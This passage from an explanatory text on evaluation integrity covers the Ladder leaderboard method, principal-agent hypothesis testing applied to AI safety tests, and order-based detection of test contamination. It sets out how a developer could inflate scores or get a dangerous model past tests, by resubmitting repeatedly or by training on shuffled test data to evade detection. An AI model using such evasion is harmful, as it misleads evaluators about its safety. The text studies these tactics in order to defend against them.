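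How well this works depends on whether the final score includes the old votes, which the policy doesn't specify. If the score uses only new votes, the inflation disappears. If it pools old and new votes, a model with an 11-point advantage from 3,000 old votes keeps about 6.6 points of it after 2,000 new ones, and the advantage falls to about one point only after 27,000 new votes.

### The Ladder

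So far the developer has only picked its best score, but it can do more damage by using each score to design its next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which participants submit answers and the organiser keeps the correct ones hidden.

Suppose the test has 500 true-or-false questions and the participant cannot answer any of them. It submits 100 sets of random answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. The kept sets are right slightly more often than chance, so the participant combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined submission scores about 60% on average, compared with about 56% for the best of the 100 random sets. With 500 random sets, the combined submission would score about 71%, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

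The Ladder prevents most of this by publishing less. The organiser chooses a margin η and works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a margin of two points, four submissions might go like this:

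| Submission | Error rate on the test | Leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | 30% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 28% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 28% |

The second submission was better than the first, but the participant learns only that it did not beat the record by enough. In the attack, nearly all the random sets would get the same response, so the participant could not tell which ones to combine.

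The proof counts how many different submissions a participant could ever arrive at. Each submission depends only on what the leaderboard has shown. Since the error rate cannot fall below zero, the record can improve only about 1/η times, and a list of those improvements determines the whole history. After k submissions, this leaves at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possibilities. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its error rate on n test questions is far from its true error rate. Adding up these chances gives the guarantee. The published best is within ε + η of the true error rate of the best submission so far, except with probability at most

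exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) + 1)

With a well-chosen margin, the error after k submissions on a test of n questions grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. On a leaderboard that publishes every score, the attack's error grows like √(k/n). Going from 1,000 submissions to 10,000 on a test of 4,000 questions multiplies √(k/n) by 3.2 but the cube root by only 1.05. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n).

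These rates describe growth, but the guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, the best choice of margin guarantees an error of at most about 22 percentage points with 95% confidence. For 30 submissions and 500 questions, the limit is about 39 points. If the participant had to choose all 30 submissions before seeing any score, a standard bound would give about 8 points. Most of the 39 points therefore comes from allowing for every way the participant could use the feedback.

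In experiments, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a test with 4,000 hidden answers, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed large false improvements, while the Ladder showed only a small one. They also reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had seen little overfitting, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to honest participants.

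The Ladder doesn't remove the inflation from picking the best of N. With thirty equally good versions and a 500-question test, the highest score would still often beat a two-point margin by luck. A margin well above the noise would prevent this but also hide real improvements. The basic method also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company with ten accounts could require a test ten times as long. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this assumption by running one Ladder for each rank instead of each team.

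The method also does not help if the developer has the answers, because the developer can then calculate its own scores. The method protects a fixed set of questions, so it does not address a developer that learns what kinds of task the test contains and trains for those, as Truong and colleagues point out.

### When a bad model is worth submitting

The Ladder limits what a developer learns from another attempt. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) work out when making the attempt is financially worthwhile. In their example, a company knows whether its drug works but the regulator doesn't, and the company must pay for a trial before it can sell the drug.

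Let C be the cost of the trial, R the profit from approval and α the chance that a worthless drug passes. A company with a worthless drug gains from applying if

α × R > C

With a trial that costs $10 million, the expected gains are:

| Profit if approved | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | +$40 million |
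| $1 billion | 1% | 0 |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million |

The usual 5% standard is therefore strict enough when approval is worth $100 million, but when it is worth $1 billion, the rate has to be at most C/R, or 1%. Suppose there are 20 worthless drugs for each good one, and a good drug passes 80% of the time. At a 5% rate, one worthless drug passes on average for every 0.8 good ones, so 56% of approved drugs don't work. If the rate is below 1%, companies with worthless drugs don't seek approval, and every approved drug works.

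Bates and colleagues prove that this rule is the safest one for a regulator who has no idea how many applicants are worthless. If nearly all potential applicants are worthless, a rule that makes worthless applications profitable leads to approvals that do more harm than good on average. When a rule makes those applications unprofitable, the worst outcome is that nobody applies.

The theorem also covers rewards that rise with the strength of the evidence. The measure of evidence is an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is worthless. One example is the likelihood ratio of "works" over "worthless". If the company's maximum permitted profit is C times the e-value, a worthless product earns at most C on average, so the company can't expect to gain by applying. If a company with a good product could choose among all such rules, its best choice would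 be an all-or-nothing rule that permits full profit if the likelihood ratio is high enough and none otherwise.

Real drug approval passes this check only for some drugs. Bates and colleagues consider a placebo that would be worth $10 billion if approved, with trials that cost $50 million in total. They calculate that its developer would lose $44 million on average if approval required two successful trials, but would gain $444 million on average if one success out of two were enough. They describe the looser rule as an extreme case, though the regulator has approved at least one drug on such evidence.

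The model assumes that the company is certain about its product. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) replace this certainty with private beliefs in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*. They find a critical evidence threshold, show that the regulator's errors rise or fall steadily on either side of it, and check the model against drug-approval data. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change as results come in.

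None of this work is about AI, but the condition is easy to apply to it. The "worthless" product is a model that its developer knows to be too dangerous, and C is the cost of one more test, which can be very low because an automated test needs only computing time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test costs $10,000 and a release is worth $1 billion. To meet the condition, the false-pass rate has to be at most 1 in 100,000. If the rate were 5%, a developer that kept submitting new versions of a dangerous model would need 20 attempts on average to pass, at a total cost of $200,000.

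The evaluator can make the test stricter. If a dangerous model does harm in at least 1% of attempts, requiring 1,146 attempts without harm lowers the false-pass rate to 1 in 100,000. That is only about four times the 299 attempts needed for a false-pass rate of 5%. A good model would also fail more often. With a true harm rate of 0.1%, it would pass about 32% of the time instead of 74%, but its developer could also retest it, and would need about three tests on average to get a pass.

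This works only if dangerous models pass purely by chance. If the grader misses a whole class of harm in one version out of a hundred, a longer test cannot bring the false-pass rate below about 1%.

Otherwise, the evaluator can require a deposit that the developer loses if the model fails. With a false-pass rate of 5% and a release worth $1 billion, a deposit of about $53 million would make a dangerous model unprofitable to submit. A limit on the number of attempts would also help, but the evaluator would have to count slightly altered versions as the same model. R is lower for a developer that expects lawsuits or lost customers after an accident, so the required rate may be less extreme. All of these remedies assume an outside evaluator, because a developer that runs its own tests and chooses what to report pays no deposit, and nobody counts its attempts.

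### Questions that a model has already seen

Even a single attempt can give an inflated score if the test questions were in the model's training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, which may include published tests, and they often keep those collections secret. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to prove in some cases that a model has seen a test, without access to its training data.

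The method uses the order of the questions. Many test sets are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the questions was equally likely before publication. A model trained without the published file is therefore no more likely to favor its order than any other. The evaluator can compare the probability the model assigns to the file as published with the probability it assigns to the file after shuffling.

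1. Compute the model's probability for the questions in their published order.
2. Shuffle the questions m times, and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, add 1, and divide by m + 1. The result is the p-value.

For a model that has not seen the file, the published order is another random order, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 orders. With 99 shuffles, it ranks first 1% of the time. An evaluator who flags a model when the p-value is at most 1% will therefore flag a clean model at most 1% of the time, whatever the model's size or design. Finding the published order more probable than one or two shuffled versions is weak evidence that a model has seen the file, because this often happens with clean models too.

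This p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the test's questions into about 50 blocks and shuffle within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This method can produce very small p-values with fewer shuffles, but its guarantee is only approximate, and the proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source.

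To see how much contamination the method can detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text with ten test sets inserted. The method gave p-values below 1 in 10 billion for every set that appeared ten or more times, but it detected none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

They then checked five public models against eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. With nearly 40 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would put the significance threshold at about 0.0013, so this result is borderline, as they acknowledge.

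The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than an alarm. The method misses questions that the model saw only once, in a different order, or in other words. A developer that deliberately trained on the test could escape detection by shuffling the questions first, which many training programs do anyway. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't provide if they offer the model only through a chat window. An alarm doesn't show how much training on the test raised the score or whether the developer knew about it.

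A false alarm can also arise if the published order was never random. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual tests and reported contamination in nearly every open model it checked. One of the tests, XQUAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model that has never seen it will still assign a higher probability to the published order, because each question makes the next one about the same passage easier to predict. Oren and colleagues had found this problem in MMLU and excluded 14 of the 57 files, because the method flagged models that could not have seen them or were very unlikely to have.

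Shuffling the questions cannot detect leaks in newer kinds of test such as Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed file to shuffle. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that 7.3% of Chatbot Arena's prompts from one December reappeared word for word in January, so a company with December's prompts had already seen part of January's test. A comparison like Epoch AI's for FrontierMath, between problems with shared and withheld solutions, does not depend on the order of the questions.

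The main weakness of the method is easy to fix if the test has not yet been published. Oren and colleagues recommend that its creators shuffle the questions at random and announce that they have done so. The shuffle makes the questions exchangeable, so the limit on false alarms no longer depends on a guess about the data.
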